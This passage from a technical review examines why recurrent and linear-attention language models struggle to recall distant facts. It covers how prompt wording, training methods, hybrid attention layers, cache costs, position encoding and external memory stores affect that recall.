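*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) proposed repeating both the document and the question when the question comes last, so that the model has already seen the question when it reads the document a second time. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks, with inputs of up to about 1,000 tokens before repetition.

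Reading the input twice can help a recurrent model, for example when it has to find the items that two lists share. A model that reads the lists once has to store the whole first list to compare it with the second, so it needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. Some recurrent designs that read both lists twice need only enough memory for the shorter list, whichever comes first. In experiments with small models, the order tended to matter most when the state was small.

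Repetition must help for some reason besides saving memory, because it also helps a Transformer, whose cache keeps the entire document from the first reading. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 improved from 48.9 to 58.8 percent, and a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer improved about as much, from 47.8 to 57.8 percent. Both designs first process the document before the question appears, so both may benefit from processing it again afterward.

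Repeating the prompt doubles the time needed to process it, but that time still grows only in proportion to length. At 32,768 tokens, Arora and colleagues found that their recurrent design, Based, could process a text twice about 12 times as fast as an optimized form of attention could process it once. That test measured only speed, and their accuracy tests used far shorter texts. Repetition also means that a document half as long is enough to reach the training length, which is a drawback for models that collapse there.

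They also trained a new model that can use later parts of the prompt when it processes earlier ones. At 1.3 billion parameters, it reached 96 percent of a Transformer's average score on these tasks. It could look ahead only within the first 1,024 tokens, though, and on 2,000-token documents it extracted 55 percent of the facts in the FDA test, while the Transformer extracted 80 percent.

### How much one layer can learn to recall

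When the question comes last, a model might fail because it can't store everything it could be asked about. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this in November 2026 by comparing what linear-attention layers can learn to recall with what language models actually recall.

They measured the capacity of about one association per 32 state values in models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The ratio mostly held as they varied the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million and divided the state among 1 to 16 heads. With a vocabulary of 32,768, it was one association per 36 values. This is close to the 37 or so expected from Koren and colleagues' result that the state needed per fact grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

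The language models in the study have 131,072 state values per layer, so each layer should be able to recall about 3,600 associations. Lindqvist and Orvieto checked this by training a single layer of that size only on recall and gradually increasing the number of associations. With 4,096 associations in a 16K-token input, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 and a plain linear-attention layer recalled 3,018.

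Experimenters also trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. During the copy, they froze the state and supplied the correct previous token at each step. Plain linear attention got 91 percent of the tokens right and DeltaNet 90 percent, but Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) got only 49 percent with a state of the same size. In 44 percent of KDA's key channels, the learned decay was so fast that a memory lost half its strength in less than one token. A layer can therefore have a large enough state for a task but fail to learn decay rates that use it.

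### What language models do with that capacity

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens of educational web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Four used linear attention (DeltaNet, GLA, Gated DeltaNet and KDA), and one used ordinary softmax attention. The rest of each layer had the same design.

They then measured how well the models predicted 16 million new tokens. Like *Zoology*, they looked separately at tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text. The table shows the softmax model's loss and how much higher or lower each linear model's loss was.

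| Predicted token | Softmax | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| End of a repeated rare pair, up to 511 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| End of a repeated rare pair, 512 or more tokens back | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Second mention of a rare token, 512 or more back, same preceding token | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |
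| Second mention of a rare token, 512 or more back, new preceding token | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |

A difference of 0.33 means the model typically gave the correct token 28 percent less probability than the softmax model did, and 0.56 means 43 percent less. On ordinary tokens, the largest deficit is about 4 percent. The last two rows show that the linear models are especially weak when the text repeats the exact cue that introduced a distant token. When the cue is new, all the models do badly, and the difference between them is much smaller.

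A copying test showed how much of this weakness training can remove. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the DeltaNet language model a passage followed by the same passage again, and supplied the correct previous tokens as it predicted the copy. With a 2,048-token passage, it got 56 percent of the tokens right, compared with 95 percent for the softmax model. With a 4,096-token passage, it scored close to the 50 percent it would get without having seen the passage, and the softmax model fell to 33 percent. The 2,048-token comparison is fairer because the passage and its copy just fit within the training length, whereas the 4,096-token passage and its copy were twice that length.

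After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8 percent accuracy at 4,096 tokens, with its state size unchanged. Further training on longer passages brought it to 98 percent at 16,384 tokens and 77 percent at 32,768. But the first round of fine-tuning damaged its general ability, cutting its accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49 to 22 percent.

### How often ordinary text rewards recall

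Lindqvist and Orvieto blame much of the difference on the training text. By their definition and counts, only 1.7 percent of tokens complete a repeated rare pair, and about 0.3 percent complete a pair from 512 or more tokens back, so a model can do well at prediction without being good at recall. *Zoology* reports a higher overall share, but it used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

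The softmax model learned to copy when trained on the same text, so a scarcity of examples can't be the full explanation. Linear attention seems to need more examples to learn to copy. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that this is because it favors recent text and focuses less sharply on individual tokens.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) reports an extreme example of such a training failure. Small Gated DeltaNet models with a short filter could recall 32 pairs almost perfectly when the questions came directly after the pairs. But when distracting tokens separated four pairs from the question, a two-layer version did no better than guessing, even with inputs of 64 tokens. Varying the distance between pairs and question during training raised one model's accuracy from 2 to 100 percent, and 7 of 10 training runs with this method passed 80 percent.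 Only 1 of 10 runs succeeded when training used more questions per sequence without varying the distance.

The number of training tokens that recall helps predict may therefore matter less than whether the model can first train on recall over short distances. The recall it learns can also be narrow. In larger language models that Boesch and Wee trained in a similar way, recall failed completely on tokens outside the range used in training.

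Some apparent limits come from training settings. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba learned associative recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, while attention worked across a much wider one. Earlier comparisons may have used learning rates outside Mamba's range and so underestimated recurrent models.

### Repeated sentences and a reweighted loss

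Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways to make ordinary training reward recall more. The first copies passages averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same text, until copies make up about 10 percent of the text. This raises the share of tokens that complete a repeated rare pair from 1.7 to 2.9 percent.

The second gives more weight in training to tokens that the model predicts better with a long context. Like LongPPL, it compares each token's log-probability given the full context with that given a shorter one, here a window of at most 512 tokens. If the difference is above 1 and the short context contains at least 128 tokens, the token's weight is e raised to that difference, up to a maximum of 5. Every other token gets a weight of 1, and all the weights are then rescaled to average 1. If the full context raises a token's probability from 2 to 8 percent, the token counts four times as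 much as an ordinary one. The method, a variant of one by Fang and colleagues, can't help with a distant cue that the model hasn't yet begun to use.

Applying either method during the last 20 percent of training improved recall. The table shows results for KDA and, for comparison, the softmax model. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column gives average perplexity on two standard text collections.

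| Model and training | Facts from documents | Questions about a passage | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| KDA, repeated sentences | 31.1 | 30.7 | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighted loss | 29.5 | 35.2 | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both | 65.4 | 36.1 | 32.8 |

Repetition mainly helped the models extract facts from documents, where the prompt resembles the wording of the text, while reweighting also improved question answering. The gains from repetition soon shrank as more was added, and when copies made up 58 percent of the text, the overall recall score was lower than at 10 percent. Using both methods throughout KDA's training raised document extraction to 48.9 percent, close to the standard softmax model's score, and increased perplexity about as much as using them only at the end.

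On rare pairs from at least 512 tokens back, all four linear models trained with both methods had a lower loss than the softmax Transformer trained without them. But the same training also improves the softmax model. When both kinds of model receive it, 60 to 71 percent of the original gap between them remains, so the linear models are still worse at recall.

### A missing colon

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the training. Lindqvist and Orvieto asked models trivia questions about documents in which they had replaced the real answer with a nonsense one, so that the models couldn't answer from general knowledge. For a question about the singer who played the Goblin King in *Labyrinth*, for example, they replaced "David Bowie" with "Syrup Check". The softmax model gave the replacement answer 16 percent of the time and KDA 14 percent. When the prompt instead repeated the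 four words that came just before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 74 and 60 percent. Scores with the original wording had understated both how much the models could retrieve and the gap between them.

RULER's needle tests are similarly sensitive to the prompt. The next table shows how often each model found a number in 4K tokens of ordinary prose. The first score in each cell is for the standard prompt, the second for the same prompt with a colon at the end, and the third for a prompt that repeats the exact words that precede the number in the text.

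| Model | Standard training | With repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| KDA | 55 / 93 / 97 | 58 / 99 / 99 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 48 / 72 / 62 | 21 / 85 / 95 |
| DeltaNet | 24 / 72 / 56 | 11 / 98 / 98 |
| GLA | 30 / 66 / 71 | 7 / 85 / 89 |

Adding a colon to the prompt tripled DeltaNet's score without changing the text the model had to remember. Repetition lowered the scores of three of the four models with the standard prompt, but raised all four with the other two prompts. When repetition was combined with reweighting, the effects varied even more by prompt. Gated DeltaNet then scored 0 with the standard prompt, 4 with the colon and 88 with the exact words.

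Length doesn't always explain these failures. With the standard prompt, the KDA model trained with both methods throughout scored 99 percent at 2K tokens, 40 percent at 4K and 97 percent at 8K. When the experimenters supplied the correct earlier tokens of the answer, its accuracy per token was at least 95 percent at all three lengths. A low needle score is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the information, unless the evaluator has tried other prompts.

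Some failures did not depend on the wording. When decoys filled the whole text, the linear models gave almost no correct answers with any prompt or training method. With the exact words as a prompt, the softmax model scored up to 99 percent when the decoys were numbers and 62 percent when they were long identifiers. A 4K text holds only a few hundred such decoys, far fewer than the pairs that one layer learned to recall when trained specifically for that task.

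### Late gates, weak incentives and capacity

Late gating can't explain most of the failures that Lindqvist and Orvieto found. When a rare name first appears in ordinary text, nothing indicates that it will return, so the gates have no relevance signal that could arrive late. The model has to store rare pairs by default, and Lindqvist and Orvieto's training methods strengthen that tendency. Late gating matters when an earlier question or instruction indicates what the model should look for.

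The two explanations are compatible, because training also determines how the gates respond. If few training examples require the model to act on a distant question, training does little to teach early layers to recognize what the question asks for. But if the main obstacle is the limited input to each gate, more training of this kind may have only a limited effect. Yarden and colleagues didn't retrain their models, and Lindqvist and Orvieto didn't test Mamba-2 or put the question first. Waleffe and colleagues expected fine-tuning on phone books to help. Repeating the gate measurements after such training would show whether relevance affects the gates at earlier layers than before.

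Accuracy could also improve if the model learned to store the whole book, even with the gates as late as before. A book of 150 entries contains 1,500 digits. At one association per 36 state values, a single layer of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 could hold about 29,000 associations. That ratio comes from linear attention trained only on recall, so it may be too optimistic for Mamba-2, but the estimate is far more than the book needs. At this length, a lack of space probably doesn't cause even the failures that occur when the question comes last.

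Capacity becomes the limit when a text contains many more facts. By the same ratio, all 20 layers of a 340-million-parameter model could hold about 73,000 associations if they divided the work perfectly and did nothing else. A million-token archive with a new fact every ten tokens would contain 100,000, more than the model could store under any training method. Because it could keep only some of them, gates that detect relevance too late would do much more harm.

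## Do hybrids with some attention layers escape the limit?

A text with 100,000 facts may be too much for a fixed-size state. Hybrid models can keep full attention in some layers, which cache an entry for every token, so the size of the recurrent state no longer limits what the model can store. But memory use grows with the text, and the attention layers can fail past the training length for other reasons. Other hybrids restrict attention to a window of recent tokens. Their memory stays constant, so they can still hold only a fixed amount of information.

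### How hybrids combine their layers

Most hybrids repeat a short pattern of recurrent and attention layers. Li's *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* ("Why do Kimi and DeepSeek appear in the same architecture diagram?", 2026) and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describe the patterns in several large open models. The table also includes Kimi Linear and Samba, a smaller research model from Ren, Liu and colleagues' *SAMBA* (2025).

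| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Ratio | What the attention layers can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | Mamba | Sliding window | 1:1 | The last 2,048 tokens |
| MiniMax-01 | Lightning Attention (a linear attention) | Full | 7:1 | The whole text |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | Full | 3:1 | The whole text |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention (69 layers) | Full (24 layers) | About 3:1 | The whole text |
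| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention (34 layers) | Sparse (11 layers) | About 3:1 | Selected parts of the whole text |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet | Sparse | 3:1 | Selected parts of the whole text |

Linear attention keeps track of a changing state, while full attention recalls exact items. *Chimera* (2026), which uses a similar mix of the two in an image generator, cites an analysis of formal sequence tasks. According to that analysis, alternating the two kinds of layer solves problems that neither can solve alone, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

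A few attention layers seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues compared several ratios of recurrent to attention layers in Kimi Linear and got the lowest loss at 3:1. At 7:1, the model fitted its training data about as well but did worse on new text. At 1:1, it predicted new text about as well as at 3:1 but needed more computing resources to run. A model with only full attention did poorly.

Sliding-window layers give much less access to old text than full-attention layers. In principle, each layer can extend the reach back by one window, so 24 layers with a window of 128 tokens could reach 3,072 tokens. But He and Garner (2025), in *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention*, point out that even a stack of such layers doesn't give access to distant tokens. In a hybrid like Samba, information from older text has to survive in the recurrent state.

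### What the cache costs

With full attention in some layers, the memory needed for n tokens is

fixed recurrent states + (attention layers) × (cache per token and layer) × n

If one layer in four keeps a full cache, the cache grows at a quarter of the usual rate, but it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The attention layers in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compress each token's key and value into one short vector. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that this vector has 576 numbers in Kimi Linear. At two bytes per number, that is 1.125 KB per token in each layer. SGLang, an open-source project for running language models, gives the same size for K3. If all 93 of K3's layers kept such a cache, a million tokens would take about 105 GB on one GPU. With 24 layers, they would take 27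 GB.

The recurrent states of the other 69 layers take only about 54 MB per GPU. The cache grows by 27 KB per token, so it exceeds them after about 2,000 tokens and is about 500 times as large at a million tokens. Compressing the cache saves far more memory than using fewer attention layers does. Uncompressed keys and values would take 48 KB per layer and token, which is more than a terabyte for the same 24 layers at a million tokens.

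Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi Linear processed prompts of 4K to 16K tokens about as fast as a version with full attention in every layer, 2.3 times as fast at 512K tokens, and 2.9 times as fast at a million. This advantage should level off at about four times, because a quarter of the layers still compare every token with all earlier ones. When generating text at a million tokens, Kimi Linear had up to six times the throughput of the full-attention version, probably in part because its smaller caches let a server handle more requests at once.

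### Position encoding and length

Full attention needs a signal for word order, and that signal can fail on long texts. Most current Transformers use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query at position t with a key at position i, only the difference matters:

(Rₜq)ᵀ(Rᵢk) = qᵀRᵢ₋ₜk

Here R is the rotation for a given position. Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. With a common setting (a base of 10,000 and 128 numbers per head), the slowest pair turns only about 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens and 108 degrees over 16,384. A model trained on 4,096-token sequences and run on 16,384 tokens therefore has to handle angles that did not occur in training.

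Ren and colleagues measured the effect in models with about 440 million parameters, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table shows each model's perplexity. The hybrids have their attention layers at different points in a stack of 12 blocks.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 11.14 | 47.23 | 249.03 |
| Sliding-window attention only | 11.12 | 10.66 | 10.57 |
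| Mamba only | 10.70 | 10.30 | 10.24 |
| Mamba, full attention in block 1 | 10.89 | 10.55 | 10.63 |
| Mamba, full attention in block 6 | 10.10 | 10.05 | 12.83 |
| Mamba, full attention in block 12 | 10.29 | 10.53 | 13.66 |
| Mamba, full attention in blocks 2 and 6 | 10.06 | 10.34 | 13.57 |
| Samba | 10.06 | 9.65 | 9.57 |
| Samba without position encoding | 10.11 | 28.97 | 314.78 |

When Ren and colleagues put full attention only in the first block, perplexity at 16K was 10.63, slightly better than at 4K. This doesn't support their statement that perplexity is "exploding" at 16K even with a single full-attention layer at the beginning of the model. With attention further up, perplexity was 27 to 35 percent higher at 16K than at 4K, which is a real failure but a mild one compared with the pure Transformer's 22-fold rise. The version with attention in the first block also had the worst perplexity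 of the hybrids at 4K, so its attention layer may have contributed too little to raise perplexity much at 16K.

Sliding windows avoid the problem because no query ever looks back more than 2,048 tokens, and the model practises all those distances in training.

Kimi Linear instead leaves position encoding out of its attention layers. These layers can still use word order because the recurrent layers below them already encode it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rotary encoding makes the model harder to adapt to longer texts because it makes the attention layers focus too much on short-range order.

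The test compared four models of the same size and training recipe, including two versions of Kimi Linear, one with rotary encoding and one without. The scores below are for contexts of 128K tokens. MRCR tests whether a model can tell similar requests apart in a long conversation. The last column averages the tests shown and four others.

| Model | RULER | MRCR | LongBench v2 | Frames | Average |
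|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 81.3 | 22.6 | 36.1 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 80.5 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Kimi Linear with rotary encoding | 78.8 | 22.0 | 35.4 | 59.9 | 51.8 |
| Kimi Linear | 84.3 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 58.8 | 54.5 |

Dropping the position encoding raised the RULER score by 5.5 points and made little difference on short tasks. Scores fell by about a point on Frames and very slightly on LongBench v2, so the benefit is mostly in retrieval. Kimi K3 also has no position encoding in any layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model without one. GLM-5.3-Flash has none in its sparse attention layers, according to gen-ai.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026).

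The same change raised Samba's perplexity at 16K from 9.57 to 314.78. Ren and colleagues don't explain why. The attention layers may have come to rely on order information in Mamba's states that became unreliable past 4,096 tokens. Unlike Samba, Kimi Linear was trained further on long texts after its main training at 4,096 tokens. If this explanation is right, attention without position encoding can handle new lengths only as well as the recurrent layers that feed it.

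### What Samba's "unlimited context" rests on

The title of the Samba paper includes the phrase "efficient unlimited context language modeling". Like a purely recurrent model, Samba can run on text of any length. The evidence that it can use such text comes from three tests.

The test at a million tokens measured only perplexity. A 1.7-billion-parameter Samba trained at a length of 4K predicted mathematical texts better as the context grew to a million tokens, while the perplexity of a pure Mamba rose slowly. Ren and colleagues report using a sliding-window evaluation with a window of 4,096 tokens, so it isn't clear how much earlier text the model could use for each prediction. Even if it could use the whole text, falling perplexity wouldn't mean that it remembered distant facts. In the table of smaller models, perplexity fell by 5 percent between 4K and 16K both in Samba and in the model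 with only sliding-window attention. Longer texts have a smaller share of hard-to-predict early tokens, which alone lowers the average.

The second test was passkey retrieval. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on 4K-token examples of the task, Samba retrieved the passkey perfectly from contexts of up to 256K tokens. A model with only sliding-window attention stayed at around 30 percent throughout the same training, so Samba's recurrent layers must have carried the passkey. Before fine-tuning, Samba did no better than the sliding-window model.

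For the third test, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a 3.8-billion-parameter Samba to look up numbers in phone books. Within the 4K training length, it came close to Llama2-7B, a Transformer with full attention, and beyond that length it did better than every other model in the test. But the longest phone book had only 480 entries, or about 8,400 tokens. The model that had learned to retain passkeys over very long distances did not do the same with phone books, where it could not recall numbers from beyond its 2,048-token window.

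### Short windows and long memory

Samba's window was half as long as its training sequences, so the model could often predict well without using its recurrent state to remember distant tokens. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) found in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* that training with a window that covers so much of the sequence can harm long-range recall.

The models alternated sliding-window layers with layers of xLSTM, a gated form of linear attention. Each had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 150 billion tokens in sequences of 16K, and they differed only in window length. Models with short windows found a single needle in 131K tokens about 30 percent of the time, while the one with a 2,048-token window almost never did. Averaged over all needle tasks and lengths, the model with the shortest window, 128 tokens, beat the one with the longest by 16 points,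 roughly 34 percent to 18.

Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to training. A 2,048-token attention window covers most of the text that helps predict the next token, and attention uses that text more precisely than the recurrent layers do, so the recurrent layers get little training in retrieval. With a 128-token window, the recurrent layers must supply any information from earlier tokens. The longer window therefore further weakens the already weak incentive that Lindqvist and Orvieto described.

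Very short windows lowered the average score on short tasks, from 40.9 with a window of 2,048 to 39.8 with a window of 128. So Cabannes and colleagues also varied the window during training, choosing 128 or 2,048 at random for each batch and using only the long window for the last 10 percent of training. The resulting model had lower perplexity than any model with a fixed window, and it matched the short-window model on needle tasks. The method also worked at 7 billion parameters.

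On more realistic tests the results were mixed. The table gives percentage scores for two types of recurrent layer.

| Window in training | xLSTM: LongBench | xLSTM: BABILong | Gated DeltaNet: needles, several queries | Gated DeltaNet: LongBench | Gated DeltaNet: BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 40.6 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| Random | 11.8 | 9.4 | 40.9 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| 2,048 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 9.0 |

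With Gated DeltaNet, the fixed long window was worst at finding needles but best on LongBench and BABILong. All the models did badly on those two tests, so small differences are hard to interpret. The needle result doesn't depend on recurrence, since Cabannes and colleagues also found that longer windows hurt needle retrieval in models that alternated sliding-window attention with full attention.

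### Retrieval in small, matched models

*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou et al., 2026) compared Transformers, Mamba models and hybrids with full attention, all with about 150 million parameters. One type of hybrid placed an attention block after every one to four Mamba blocks. The other ran attention and Mamba side by side in each layer and learned to blend their outputs.

In the main task, the model reads a string of random tokens followed by two tokens from that string, and must reproduce the three tokens that came after them. Pure Mamba models needed roughly ten times as many examples as the hybrids to learn the task. Even one attention block for every four Mamba blocks made a large difference, and hybrids with more frequent attention learned faster than a pure Transformer.

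Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained all the models on strings of at most 100 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The Transformer with rotary encoding did poorly on longer strings, while a Transformer without position encoding did about as well as Mamba-2. Both types of hybrid stayed near perfect until the strings were about ten times the training length, even though their attention used rotary encoding. These hybrids had the most attention layers of any the team built, so a model with one attention layer in four might not do as well. A thousand tokens is also a very short text, and the result mainly concerns generalization to new lengths.

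The hybrids did worse than Transformers on a second task, giving the position of a token in the string, so adding attention doesn't give a hybrid every ability of a Transformer. Models with Mamba blocks first learned the positions near the beginning and end and only gradually those in between, while Transformers learned all positions at about the same rate.

### Advertised lengths and published scores

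Kimi Linear supports a million tokens, but the comparison with full attention stops at 128K. It is good evidence that a hybrid can match full attention on retrieval at that length. The compared models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the released model on 5.7 trillion, so the released model's scores may well be higher.

Moonshot advertises a context length of a million tokens for Kimi K3. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model, describes four training stages that raised the length from 8K to that figure. Long inputs should therefore produce fewer unfamiliar states than in a model trained only up to a few thousand tokens. Kimi (2026) reports one result with the full window, a score of 90.4 on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. The standard setup condensed the model's history once it reached 300K tokens, but this result was obtained without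 condensing. The score shows that K3 can work productively with a long search history, but not how often that history came near a million tokens or how reliably the model could retrieve a detail from its beginning. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, looked for a needle, RULER or LongBench score for K3 and found none.

The Chinese company Z.ai advertises a context length of 1,048,576 tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Z.ai, the recurrent layers capture local relationships while the sparse layers retrieve from the whole text (Yang, 2026, *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash*). Per layer, the average cache is 4.44 times smaller than in GLM-5.3, the larger model in the series, and attention needs about a third of the computation. These savings make the advertised length practical to offer, but the figures don't measure recall.

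Experiments on Qwen models suggest that recurrent memory still limits recall in a hybrid. In *HLA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, which combine Gated DeltaNet with attention. They froze all the original weights and trained a small addition that selects, for each query, which earlier stretches of text influence the recurrent state. Scores rose by up to 4.0 points on RULER and 5.6 on LongBench v2. If the attention layers had already handled all distant recall, better recurrent memory should not have helped. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the recurrent layers matter, since the Kimi Linear and Gated DeltaNet hybrids differed by 3.8 points on RULER.

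### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax has changed its mind about hybrids more than once. Li reports that MiniMax first wanted to use only linear attention, and that a model with about 15 billion parameters performed almost as well as a Transformer. But the team found that larger models had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, so it put one layer of full attention after every seven linear ones. After about 3,700 smaller training experiments, MiniMax trained the 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-01 this way and released it in January 2025 with a context length of 4 million tokens. Zhong Yiran, who led the design, described the hybrid as a fallback.

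As MiniMax scaled up further, the hybrid fell behind full attention on multi-hop reasoning, which requires linking several conditions and intermediate conclusions. The benchmarks used for MiniMax-01 had not revealed this weakness. After the team designed new tests and changed the training, hybrids caught up again in small experiments. But the team couldn't rule out other weaknesses that would appear only in larger models or harder tasks, and it returned to full attention for its next model, M2.

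Kimi Linear's hybrid beat full attention on many benchmarks, but that doesn't fully answer MiniMax's concern about losses that benchmarks miss. Moonshot nevertheless moved in the opposite direction from MiniMax, using less full attention in the much larger K3. According to LMSYS (2026), K3 uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, whereas the earlier Kimi K2.5 used it in all 61.

MiniMax also soon moved away from full attention. AI agents build up long histories of searches, code and error messages, and rereading them in full at every step took too much computation. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention and needs about a twentieth of the previous model's computation per token at a million tokens. In November 2026, Moonshot made a similar change in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers but replaces full attention in the other 24 with a sparse form that reads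 at most 2,048 selected tokens per query.

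## Can memory outside the fixed state extend the usable context?

The counting argument against fixed-size states rests on the assumption that the model can use only its state when a question arrives. Hybrids avoid this limit with attention layers that keep a cache. A model can also keep its fixed-size state and use a separate store, such as an archive of earlier text or a memory that it reads through commands.

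When memory outside the fixed state improves a score, the model itself may be using a longer input, or a retrieval system may be finding a short passage and giving the model a much easier task. The difference hardly matters to a user asking about one fact, but it matters a lot when the answer depends on the whole input, because then no short passage contains the answer.

### Archiving text and replaying it

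Schmidhuber (2026), in *History Replays Itself*, adds an archive called NoteBank to recurrent models that have already finished training. It works in three stages:

1. While the model reads, NoteBank selects some passages and stores their text. It does this before any question is known.
2. When a question comes, NoteBank searches the archive. It uses the model's own internal features both to write the notes and to find them again, so it needs no separate embedding model or trained retriever.
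3. The model processes the retrieved passages again, like any other text, and answers.

Replay makes a distant fact recent again by putting it back into the model's input. At one million tokens, it raised Gated DeltaNet's average on six of RULER's retrieval tasks from 1.7 to 70.3 percent. Schmidhuber saw no significant decline between 4K and a million tokens. Stable performance is plausible for this design, since the replayed passages don't have to get longer when the text does. But the archive does grow, so the result is also evidence that the selection and search still work at a million tokens.

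NoteBank adds at most 0.025 percent to the calculated computation, equivalent to reading about 250 extra tokens when the input is a million tokens long. This implies that it replays very little text.

Its stored context takes about 1/2,600 as much space as the full attention cache of a Transformer with the same width and depth. For a million tokens, with 24 layers of width 2,048 and 16-bit numbers, the full cache would take about 197 GB and the stored context about 76 MB. The saving would be smaller compared with Transformers that share or compress keys and values.

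Schmidhuber also reports gains on LongBench and on MemoryAgentBench, in experiments that extend to an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. But NoteBank is a retrieval system, even though it is built from the model's own parts, and it does not improve the recurrent memory itself. If NoteBank doesn't archive a detail, the model has only its state, which alone scored 1.7 percent at a million tokens.

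### Saving states instead of text

An archive can also hold recurrent states. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval*, split the input into chunks, such as separate documents. A Mamba-2 model reads each chunk from a zero state, and the system saves the final state sᵢ and a key kᵢ that describes it. The model then reads the question to produce a query vector u, and the system mixes the saved states:

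s₀ = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · u) sᵢ

Here σ is a softmax. The model reads the question again, this time starting from s₀, and answers.

If every chunk gets the same weight, the method does about as well as reading the chunks in sequence, and both get worse as the number of chunks grows. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-2 separately for each task, using weights that depend on the question. On most tasks, its accuracy stayed nearly constant with several times as many chunks as in training.

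The store can grow without limit, but everything the model uses for one answer must fit into a single mixed state. Mixing only the few highest-weighted chunks worked as well as mixing all of them, or better, unless the number was so small that it excluded an important chunk. The model also encodes each chunk separately, so it can't connect information across documents during encoding.

*Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and Deng, 2026) makes saved states part of the recurrent model, so the model's memory grows with the text. It requires an amount of computation between that of a recurrent model and that of full attention, depending on the variant. Transformers were still the most accurate in the paper's recall tests.

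Log-linear attention makes the memory grow much more slowly. It divides the earlier text into blocks whose lengths are powers of two, with the shortest nearest the current token, and gives each block its own state. For example, 13 tokens form blocks of 8, 4 and 1. According to the summary *Log LinearAttention*, memory and computation per generated token grow with the logarithm of the length of the text, and training on T tokens takes time proportional to T log T. Versions based on Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet improved recall on several benchmarks.

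These states belong to the model, so its own memory grows, but only a little. At a million tokens there are at most about 20 states, and the oldest block's state has to represent 524,288 tokens. The proof by Wen and colleagues covers any recurrent memory that grows more slowly than the text, so this memory must also eventually fail at general retrieval. *Dynamic Linear Attention* (2026) reports that existing methods with several states still get notably worse as the context grows.

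### Letting the model act on an outside store

A model can also control what it reads from and writes to external memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) first proves a limit on what fixed-memory models can do without this ability. The theorem covers long-form generation, meaning tasks in which the number of likely answers grows without limit as the problems get harder. Adding two n-digit numbers is an example, because the number of possible sums grows roughly tenfold with each digit.

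More precisely, take the smallest set of answers that covers a share α of the cases. In a long-form task, this set keeps growing with the difficulty n. By the same counting argument that Jelassi and colleagues applied to copying, a fixed-memory model eventually has too few possible states to produce all these answers. From some difficulty n₀ onward,

error ≥ 1 − α

For addition, the argument works for any α above zero, so the error must approach 100 percent.

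As in the proof by Wen and colleagues, intermediate reasoning doesn't help. A single tool call doesn't help either, because the model has to read the whole result into its state before it answers.

If a model can call an external memory tool an unlimited number of times, its fixed state no longer limits the context it can use. Malach and colleagues give the model a simple tool with a pointer that moves left or right and reads or writes one symbol at a time. This is enough to imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The recurrent state only has to hold the current step of the procedure. There are finitely many combinations of step and symbol, so sufficiently long training examples can show the model nearly all of them, and it can then carry out the procedure for any length.

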